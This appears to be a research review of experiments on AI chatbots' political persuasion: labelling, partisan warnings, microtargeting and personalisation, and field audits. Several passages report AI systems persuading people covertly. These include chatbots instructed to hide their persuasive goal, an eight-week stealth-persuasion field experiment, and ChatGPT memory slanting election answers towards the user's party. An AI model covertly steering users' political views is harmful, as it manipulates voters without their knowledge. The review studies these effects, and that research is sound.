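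Opinions moved 9.74 points on average. Everyone read a message, so this is a before-and-after change, but the labels were assigned at random. The average change was 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label, and none of the differences was significant. After adjustment for starting opinion, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the AI label and no label was −1.7 to 2.0 points, so a large penalty for the AI label is very unlikely.

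Disbelief does not explain the result, because 94.6 per cent of people who saw the AI label believed it. Excluding people who doubted their label widened the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.8 points, just short of significance. The comparison with the no-label group is harder to interpret, because 31 per cent of that group guessed that an AI had written the message.

Gallegos and colleagues also tested whether the AI label's effect varied with party, knowledge of the topic, experience with AI, education or age. The appendix to their 2025 preprint gives the results for each group. Negative numbers mean the label made the message less persuasive.

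| Group | AI label compared with human label | AI label compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −2.9 | −1.2 |
| Republicans | +2.5 | +4.7 |
| Independents | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Low knowledge of the topic | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Moderate knowledge | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| High knowledge | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| Less experience with AI | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| More experience with AI | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| No bachelor's degree | +0.6 | +1.0 |
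| Bachelor's degree or more | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Younger half | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Older half | −3.1 | −1.4 |

The only one of these figures that remained significant after correction for multiple tests was in the older half of the sample, where the AI label was 3.1 points less persuasive than the human label. The AI label was not significantly less persuasive than no label, so the human expert label may have increased persuasion among older people, rather than the AI label reducing it. A direct test of whether the label's effect changes with age was not significant (p = 0.073).

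The gap between the AI and human labels did not vary significantly with knowledge (p = 0.16), experience with AI (p = 0.92) or education (p = 0.08). But the experiment was designed to detect a 3-point difference between labels in the whole sample, so it could easily have missed differences of that size between groups.

The tests by party compare Democrats and Republicans with the 6 per cent or so of participants who were neither Democrats, Republicans nor independents, rather than with each other. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that Republicans responded to the AI label 5 to 6 points more favourably than Democrats did, with a standard error of about 2.7. That difference would be significant on its own, but not after correction for the other moderators. There is still some reason to take it seriously, because *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot,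 van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which partisan Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when the source was an AI rather than a person.

### Chatbots with different labels

In a live conversation, labelling an AI may not change how much it persuades people, because they already know what they are talking to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive AI about one of 60 policies. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one that stayed on screen throughout. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent of people said afterwards that they had talked with an AI. Nearly a third of those shown no label remembered seeing one.

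Researchers can create a larger contrast by telling some people that the chatbot is human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people. The AI argued against conspiracy theories, as in earlier research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, and was equally effective whether people thought they were talking with an AI or a human expert.

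Natasha Goel and her colleagues compared how well AI and human sources made people less certain of false beliefs, and looked at whether persuasion depended on how neutral people thought AI was. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) point out that Goel's team measured those perceptions of neutrality but did not change them. People who consider AI neutral may differ from others in many ways, so a link between that belief and persuasion would not show that one causes the other.

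In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) found that a chatbot labelled Chinese persuaded Americans about as well as the same chatbot labelled American. They introduced it to 403 people as either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. It argued against each person's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Before the chat, people had less faith in ZhengheAI's integrity and good intentions but considered it just as competent. Opinions moved 10.4 points on average, with no significant difference between the two labels.

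The sample was too small to settle the question. A rough calculation suggests it could rule out a difference of 5 points but not one of 3. Liu and colleagues also excluded people who could not recall the model's name or country, and they had no neutral chat for comparison. The only significant moderator was collective narcissism, a defensive belief that one's nation is great and deserves more recognition. People who scored higher on it changed their opinions less, whichever country the chatbot seemed to come from. The researchers had not predicted this, so it needs replication.

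### Why some studies find a penalty for AI

Results differ across experiments. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, cite a study by Teigen and colleagues which found that an AI label could make political arguments less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of health misinformation, though strong arguments partly offset this.

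Ballot and colleagues present the most direct challenge. They studied 554 British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, each of whom discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI reduced belief by 7.9 points when people knew it was an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine.

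Part of the gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, which left about 182. If those 87 had moved no more than people in the neutral chat, the full group's average would have been about 9 points, barely above the AI-label group's. If they had moved as far as the AI-label group, the gap between labels would have been 4 points instead of 6. The AI also wrote in a deliberately human, less polite style under both labels, which may have seemed odd coming from a machine. However, Boissin and colleagues found that conversational style did not change the label's effect.

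The topic may matter too, as Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is at stake. This seems to conflict with the idea that people who care about an issue judge the argument rather than its source. But people who think carefully may also consider who is speaking and why, because that is relevant evidence. Attitudes towards AI may also have become more negative since the earlier experiments.

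Some of the other disagreements arise because studies measure different outcomes. People often say they trust AI less than human authors, but a message they rate as less credible can still change their opinion. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had equal effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's stated intentions. The wording of the label could also matter. Gallegos and colleagues called their AI an expert, which may have cancelled out the penalty from a plain "AI-generated" label.

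Labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. A photograph is evidence mainly because a camera recorded something that happened, so learning that an AI made the picture removes most of its value as evidence. The strength of an argument depends much less on who makes it. If college sports bring in billions of dollars, that is as good a reason to pay athletes when an AI mentions it as when a person does.

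### Warnings that the chatbot is on the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison changed a different belief about the speaker. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Two of these beliefs were that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view.

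Before the chat, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general warning that AI can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Democrats read about his million-dollar donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. All the information was factual and the photographs were genuine.

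Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger partisan warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a drop 28 per cent smaller (95 per cent interval 16 to 40). The milder partisan warning made the drop 23 per cent smaller. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 per cent abandoned it completely without a warning, compared with 22 per cent after the stronger warning.

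The warning may have weakened persuasion more than these figures suggest. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose participants who agreed with a mistaken statement, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the change. If it accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the stronger warning reduced the persuasive effect from 1.00 to 0.66, or by about a third.

The warning worked on members of both parties. Its effect was larger among Democrats, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.40), and the sample was too small to detect a modest difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that the effect did not vary significantly with strength of partisanship, hostility towards the other party, trust in AI, knowledge of the topic, or whether the mistaken belief suited the person's party.

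People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, judging by an AI model's comparisons of pairs of transcripts. There was little sign that they dismissed the chatbot's points out of hand. This fits theories of motivated reasoning, but a sensible person might also respond this way on learning that an adviser has an agenda, so the transcripts can't show whether people were reasoning badly.

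### Why a partisan label does more than an AI label

The general warning about AI bias is the best clue to why the two labels differ. It had almost no effect, with a difference of 0.03 points from no warning on the same scale, according to tables in the preprint by DiGiuseppe and Robison. People told that an AI may be wrong in some unspecified direction have no reason to adjust their view either way, but people told that it leans towards the other party have a reason to expect that it has left out the best evidence for their own side.

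If people think the chatbot would argue for a position whether or not it was true, its doing so gives them no evidence that the position is true. Similarly, they learn nothing from a fact-checker who seems to reject a claim whether or not it is true. Only facts and reasoning that they can judge for themselves still count as evidence, which may be why most of the persuasive effect remained even with the stronger warning.

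Learning that a party leader such as Trump opposes a policy is a reason to doubt the policy, but not to think that someone else's argument for it is dishonest. People can therefore take both the leader's position and the argument into account, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found. Political conflict can reduce persuasion more when it makes the whole exchange hostile. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite an experiment by Jin Woo Kim in which evidence about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, moved people 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions, but 3 points when Kim first reinforced their party identity and then presented the evidence uncivilly.

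The speaker's motives can matter even without a party label. In a third version of their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two groups. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though the AI's instructions and behaviour were the same. The effect did not vary significantly with people's starting opinion. The disclosure revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

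### How attacks on AI could divide the parties

Even if warnings work about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, the parties could still come to differ because one hears more warnings than the other. Trump has often called AI "woke" and has signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and Elon Musk says training data gives the models a left-wing bias. Prominent Democrats have raised different concerns, such as racial and gender bias, and some activists on the left are urging people to quit ChatGPT over political donations by AI companies and their executives. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

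Suppose a chat would otherwise move members of both parties by 10 points, and hearing a partisan warning reduces that shift by 28 per cent. If 80 per cent of Republicans but 20 per cent of Democrats have heard one, Republicans will move 7.8 points on average and Democrats 9.4. This gap would arise even if both parties were equally susceptible and heard the same arguments. It is about as large as the gap between Trump and Harris supporters in the American election experiment, but in the opposite direction.

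Real attacks could have more or less effect than this. Participants read the experimental warning moments before the chat, while most voters will have heard a politician's complaint weeks earlier and may have forgotten it. But they may also hear it many times, from people they trust. A sleeper effect seems unlikely to restore the chatbot's persuasiveness, because it depends on people learning of the bias after they have taken in the argument. Someone who already suspects a chatbot of bias will read its arguments with that in mind, or choose a different chatbot.

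## Experiments that tailor the argument to the listener

If different arguments work on different people, a campaign can persuade more people by giving each person the argument most likely to work on them. Microtargeting means using data about people to choose which message each person or small group receives. Personalisation means fitting a message, or a chatbot's replies, to what the persuader knows about one listener. Both became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target voters in the 2016 American election. But in the largest set of experiments with chatbots, using personal data added less than half a point to the persuasive effect.

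### When tailoring pays

Suppose a campaign wants to persuade two equally large groups and has two messages. The first moves group A by 5 points and group B by 3, and the second does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves opinion by 4 points on average, while sending each group the message that works better on it moves opinion by 5. If the two groups responded alike to each message, tailoring would add no benefit.

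The general rule is

gain = Σ w(g) × max τ(g, m) − max Σ w(g) × τ(g, m)

Here w(g) is the share of people in group g, τ(g, m) is the effect of message m on that group, and each maximum is taken over the messages. The first part is the average effect when every group gets its best message, and the second is the average effect of the best single message. The gain is zero whenever the same message is best for every group.

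A large difference in susceptibility is not enough to make microtargeting worthwhile. If two messages each move group A by 8 points and group B by 2, it makes no difference which message each group gets. Microtargeting helps only to the extent that different arguments work best on different groups. If messages mostly move groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, as Coppock argues, the benefit should be small.

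The campaign also has to know which message suits whom. In the first example, a campaign that guesses correctly with probability p moves opinion by 5p + 3(1 − p) points. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, it moves opinion by 4.2 points. If it is right half the time, it moves opinion by 4 points, the same as sending everyone one message. A small gain from tailoring in an experiment can mean that people respond alike or that the persuader guesses badly.

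### Learning which advertisement works on whom

Researchers can avoid guessing which message suits which person by testing the messages first. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and their colleagues did this in a 2022 study described in the MIT News report *Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video advertisements about it. The two policies were universal basic income and an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021. The researchers used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. In a second phase, over 5,000 people saw either the advertisement predicted to work best on them, the one that had done best overall, or one chosen at random.

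Targeting advertisements by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Adding more characteristics, up to four, brought no further benefit. The gain varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller still in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign, so the 70 per cent figure does not apply generally.

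Extra characteristics may have added nothing because people's responses do not differ in more complicated ways, or because the model had too little data to learn how they differ. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 16 groups. With 23,000 people split between two policies, each group would have about 700 members per policy, spread across all the advertisements and the control condition. Differences between subgroup effects are hard to estimate even with much larger groups.

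The main economic obstacle to microtargeting in politics is that campaigns seldom get reliable information about how people voted or what they now think. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling widgets, by contrast, soon learns whether someone bought one and can keep improving its targeting. Language models seem to offer a way around the problem because they can write a tailored message in seconds without any testing, but any prediction of what will work is then a guess.

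### Messages that AI writes for one reader

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether GPT-4's messages are more persuasive when tailored to the reader. Participants answered questions about themselves, and software passed up to nine of their demographic and political attributes to GPT-4, which wrote a short message for each participant. Other participants read a message tailored to attributes they did not have, or a generic message that GPT-4 had written to be as persuasive as possible. The table gives the persuasive effects in points.

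| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong attributes | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Overall, tailored and generic messages were not significantly different in persuasiveness (p = 0.23), although the generic ones were significantly more persuasive on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more attributes to tailor to made no significant difference. Tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people, but age was the only one of six characteristics to show a significant difference.

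Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may inaccurately represent what groups believe, or treat all members of a group as if they held its most common view. The best argument on an issue may also have nothing to do with the reader's attributes, in which case a short message that focuses on the reader's age or religion has less room for that argument.

Tailoring worked in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), where messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than messages without personalisation. The seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, an average of about 255 each. Teeny and Matz also warned against treating the null result with GPT-4 as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and said they had expected later experiments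 to find some advantage from tailoring.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched political advertisements to people's personalities and found a small benefit in four studies. They estimated that a perfectly matched advertisement shown to 100,000 people would persuade 2,490 more of them than one with a typical mismatch, and 11,405 more than one with the worst match.

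### Debates with and without personal data

A chatbot has more chances than a leaflet to use information about the person it is addressing. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned 900 Americans to debate either a person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The topics ranged from ones on which few people have strong views, such as whether to keep the penny, to ones on which many do, such as race in college admissions.

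An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), describes the procedure. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, then learned which side they had to defend, regardless of their own opinion. Each side had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants then rated their agreement again.

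GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent (95 per cent interval 26 to 161) compared with human opponents who had no personal data. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Because the opponents differed both in being human or AI and in having personal data, isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

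Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant too, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* because they had made a calculation error. The odds were 49 per cent higher with personal data, but the interval runs from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher (p = 0.07). This result is compatible with either no benefit from personalisation or a very large one. The comparison involves only about 300 debates, which is too few to settle whether personalisation helps.

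### Customised messages and dialogue

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two larger experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message customised with the person's demographic and political details
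- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds

The control groups read or chatted about board games. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that persuasion would increase in the order listed. Instead, the first three methods had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. Effects were generally between 2.5 and 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they rule out a large benefit from customisation but could have missed one of half a point.

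The motivational interview may have done poorly because GPT-4 was told not to introduce new arguments. It is harder to explain why direct conversation did no better than a generic message, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than 200-word messages. This may be because Argyle's team told GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. Both kinds of conversation also used the person's details, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of dialogue from that of customisation.

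### The largest test of personalisation

The British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025 were large enough to detect very small gains. They involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, which brought the count of participants to 76,977. In some conversations, the model received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In others, the researchers also used nine more details, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, to train the model or to select its replies.

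Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method of personalisation added as much as one point. Other changes to the chatbot had larger effects, as the table shows. It compares the first six strategies with a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
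| Choose freely among all the strategies | 1.37 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debate | 1.26 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 |
| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 |
| Use personal data instead of none | 0.43 |
| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Two other ways of adapting to the listener, appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views, made the chatbot less persuasive. They also led it to supply fewer facts. In the last of the three studies, the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on evidence, but about two when told to use either strategy.

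Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ little in which messages work on them. That is probably right for the kinds of data they used, but the result does not prove it, because a model that guesses badly which messages will work on whom gains little even when people differ a lot. The chatbots without personal data could also adapt, since participants shared their views during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure the gain from knowing something about a person beforehand and leave out much of the gain from responding to that person. The effects in the American election experiment likewise include whatever the chatbots gained from knowing each voter's preference and reasons.

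### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers compare tailored messages with different alternatives. In the example with two messages, a matched message moves people 5 points and a mismatched one 3. That is a difference of 2 points, but the gain over sending everyone the same message is only 1 point. The estimates by Simchon and colleagues compare well-matched advertisements with badly matched ones, so they can overstate what a campaign would gain. Among the GPT-4 messages about NATO, those tailored to the reader's real attributes easily beat those tailored to the wrong ones, but the generic message beat both.

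The results also depend on how persuasion is measured. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advertisement was, and counted those who rated it above the midpoint of a five-point scale as persuaded. But people may rate an advertisement highly because they like its style or already agree with it. The same problem affects research from the University of Amsterdam (2025), in which voters judged advertisements about their own concerns to be more persuasive than generic ones, especially when the advertisements also mentioned a party they favoured. Experiments that measured opinions before and after AI-written messages or conversations found smaller gains from tailoring, or none.

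The studies also used different kinds of personal data. Personality may reveal more than age or education about the tone that someone responds to. But the personality studies by Simchon and colleagues relied on ratings, so they cannot show whether the type of data or the type of outcome produced the benefit. Tappin and colleagues had data on how similar people had responded to the same advertisements, which is more useful than personality or demographic data. That may be why their gain was so much larger than those from models that had to predict responses without such data.

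Tailoring may also change the argument less than it seems to. When Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument of each message, the summaries of customised and generic messages on the same side largely overlapped. Their experiments therefore tested whether the same argument works better in a customised form, and provide little evidence on whether different people need different arguments.

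Choosing a better message for everyone may be more effective than tailoring messages to each listener. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners are bad at predicting which advertisements will work on people unlike themselves, and so miss many of the gains from picking the right one.

### What half a point is worth

Adding 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 improves it by 5 per cent. A campaign could achieve the same total change by holding 5 per cent more conversations without personal data. If each conversation costs £1, including the cost of finding someone to talk to, that person's data is worth at most about 5p. Telling the model to concentrate on evidence costs almost nothing and adds five times as much to the effect as using personal data.

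The calculation changes if the campaign has already reached everyone who is willing to talk. If it holds a million conversations and opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a shift of 8.5 points moves about 85,000 people across the midpoint, and personalisation moves another 4,300. Those extra 4,300 could decide a close election, but most of the effect would come from the conversations themselves, not the personal data.

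### Choosing the person instead of the message

Data about people can also help a campaign decide whom to contact. If groups A and B each make up half the population, and every message moves A by 8 points and B by 2, matching messages to groups gains nothing. But a campaign that can contact only half the population will move the people it reaches by an average of 8 points if it contacts only group A, compared with 5 if it contacts people at random. Choosing whom to contact can therefore help when some people are easier to persuade than others, even if the same message works best on everyone. The distinction between choosing messages and choosing people also matters for legal limits on targeting.

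The British experiments suggest that choosing whom to persuade could matter more than personalising the message. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the position. Approaching only people who disagreed would have added 5.8 points per conversation, over 13 times the gain from personalisation. Much of this difference probably arose because these people had further to move, rather than because they were easier to persuade, but that distinction need not matter to a campaign.

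A campaign needs to care whether people change their votes, and strong opponents can shift their views a long way without switching sides. Opponents may also be less willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot when nobody is paying them to. The most useful people to approach may therefore be those near the middle who will agree to a conversation. To find them, a campaign needs data on people's willingness to talk as well as their opinions.

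A campaign can also target selected groups to discourage them from voting. PsyPost describes a study that linked online advertisements of this kind to lower turnout. Because advertisers choose who sees these advertisements, those people may already differ from others in how likely they are to vote. Such a campaign can show its whole audience the same advertisement, because its advantage comes from choosing the audience.

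### Longer records and better predictions

These experiments used little personal data compared with what a chatbot could collect. At most, they used an opinion, a short explanation and nine other facts. A chatbot that stores months of conversations may have information about what someone worries about, whom they trust and which explanations have changed their mind before. That information could also slant the chatbot's answers when nobody has told it to persuade.

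Adding attributes did not make the advertisements of Tappin and colleagues or the messages of Hackenburg and Margetts more persuasive, so more data does not necessarily mean more persuasion. But a record of how someone responded to past arguments is more directly relevant than their age or religion. The British experiments gave mixed evidence on whether data from past conversations makes personalisation more effective. Some of their chatbots used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, to pick the most promising of several possible replies. In one study, personalisation added 0.8 to 0.9 points with the second model and between −0.2 and 0.3 points without it. In the next study the pattern reversed, with 0.35 points with the second model and 0.77 without it, so the earlier difference may have been chance.

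Researchers could test the effect of long personal records by giving a chatbot a participant's own chat history, a stranger's history or none, and having it argue for the same position each time. They could then compare the participant's own history with no history to see how much the record adds to persuasion, and with the stranger's to see how much depends on the record being the participant's own.

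Testing whether it helps to choose whom to persuade requires a different design. Researchers would first use earlier data to predict whose views will change most, then randomly assign people within that group, and within a group of others, to a persuasive or neutral chat. They would also have to invite people who had not signed up for a paid survey and record who refused, since a campaign gains nothing from finding persuadable people who will not talk to its chatbot.

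## Chatbots and campaigns observed outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, how far a group's average opinion shifts depends on how much of the effect lasts, as well as on how many people chatbots reach and how far those people move:

lasting shift = share reached × persuasive effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose chatbots reach 40 per cent of group A and move those people 2 points, and reach 10 per cent of group B and move those people 4 points. Group A shifts by 0.8 points on average and group B by 0.4, even though the people reached in group B respond twice as strongly. If 40 per cent of the effect remains a month later, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025, the remaining shifts are 0.32 and 0.16 points. For these to be equal, group B would have to retain twice as large a share of the effect as group A.

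The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters most. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

### Who asks chatbots about elections

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February. About half used chatbots, a quarter used them daily, and 13 per cent got news from them. In October, Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults and found that only 8 per cent were using chatbots for information about the coming midterm elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

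In the United States, 11 per cent of adults under 50 and 4 per cent of older adults use AI chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Most of that gap exists because older people use chatbots less in general. In February, 57 per cent of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 50 and over, and about three-quarters of people over 65 never used a chatbot.

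If older people are also harder to persuade, as the Polish election experiment suggested, the gap in average effect between age groups widens. Suppose everyone who asked a chatbot about the election moved 10 points. Adults under 50 would shift by 1.1 points on average and older adults by 0.4. If the older users moved only half as far, the average shift among older adults would be 0.2 points, less than a fifth of that among adults under 50.

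Democrats and Republicans now differ in their attitudes to AI, but attitudes do not reliably predict who uses it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties had hardly differed. Adults under 30 are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effects on society and on themselves, yet young people use it most, so Democrats' lower confidence may not mean that they avoid chatbots.

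Most people who used chatbots for election information wanted facts. Seventy-six per cent looked for candidates' positions and 71 per cent checked things they had heard elsewhere. Forty per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. Unlike in most experiments, nobody had told these chatbots to take a side, and Aldahoul and colleagues detected no persuasive effect from chatbots without such instructions.

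### Why estimates run from 8 to 40 per cent

Other surveys give much higher figures than Pew's. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University report by the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center in which 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election-related information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 people by the firm Change Research, which produced a figure between the other two. In that poll, 15 per cent of voters planned to get political information from chatbots, with young voters and voters of colour the most likely to do so.

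The surveys measured different things. Pew's figure covers only people who were using chatbots at the time for information about one set of elections, a much narrower group than people who have ever used AI for anything related to elections. Change Research asked about intentions, which people don't always carry out, and weighted its sample to match registered voters, who probably follow politics more closely than other adults.

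Some people may also count the AI summaries above search results, which six in ten adults told Pew they read. A study of persuasive conversations should leave them out because nobody converses with them, but a study of how much AI-written political text people see should include them. In that case, even 40 per cent may be too low.

The figure chosen for the share of the public reached matters as much as any difference between groups in the experiments. If each person reached moves 5 points, the public shifts by an average of 0.4 points when that share is 8 per cent and 2 points when it is 40 per cent.

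### What ChatGPT tells voters of different parties

ChatGPT can use earlier conversations to tailor its answers, so a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question may get different replies. The Princeton researchers tested this between 31 October and 3 November 2026 with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each participant's own account to ask ChatGPT about candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. It asked every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

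ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the ordinary gap between two answers in the same setting. Memory widened the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, it moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's party. The difference seemed to come from emphasis, since the sources and tone hardly changed.

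Individual answers could change much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, both with memory on. In contrast, McQue (2026) reports for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. Both accounts can be right, because the audit covered only ChatGPT and a fixed set of questions.

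The results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. Participants agreed to let a browser extension use their accounts, so they may not be typical. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often still access a user's name and approximate location, so the audit may understate how much answers depend on who is asking.

This kind of tailoring could push the parties apart, unlike parallel persuasion, in which both sides hear the same information and move in the same direction. But the average slant is slight, and the audit did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. The choice of chatbot and topic may matter more. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

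### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot that people use every day could persuade them without announcing it. The preregistered field experiment included 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

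Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The participants were persuadable, since the open conversation worked about as well as those in laboratory experiments. The hidden persuasion may have had so little effect because the policy seldom came up, because a few passing remarks persuade less than a sustained argument, or both.

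Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. The experiment is the best available evidence on ordinary use, because it combines random assignment with conversations that people started for their own reasons. However, it covers only one kind of policy, and chatbots might have more chances to persuade on a subject that people often raise with them. It also does not establish whether the effect differs between political or demographic groups. If the experiment's three groups were about equal in size, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations would be hard to distinguish from zero even in the whole sample, and comparing it between Democrats and Republicans would be much harder.

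### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can raise subjects with voters themselves, and in 2026 some used chatbots to hold text conversations with them. *Campaign text messages could soon get more effective — and annoying* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots trained to sound like the candidate. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns load the bots with approved material, and the bots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used them, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted another way to make voters feel heard.

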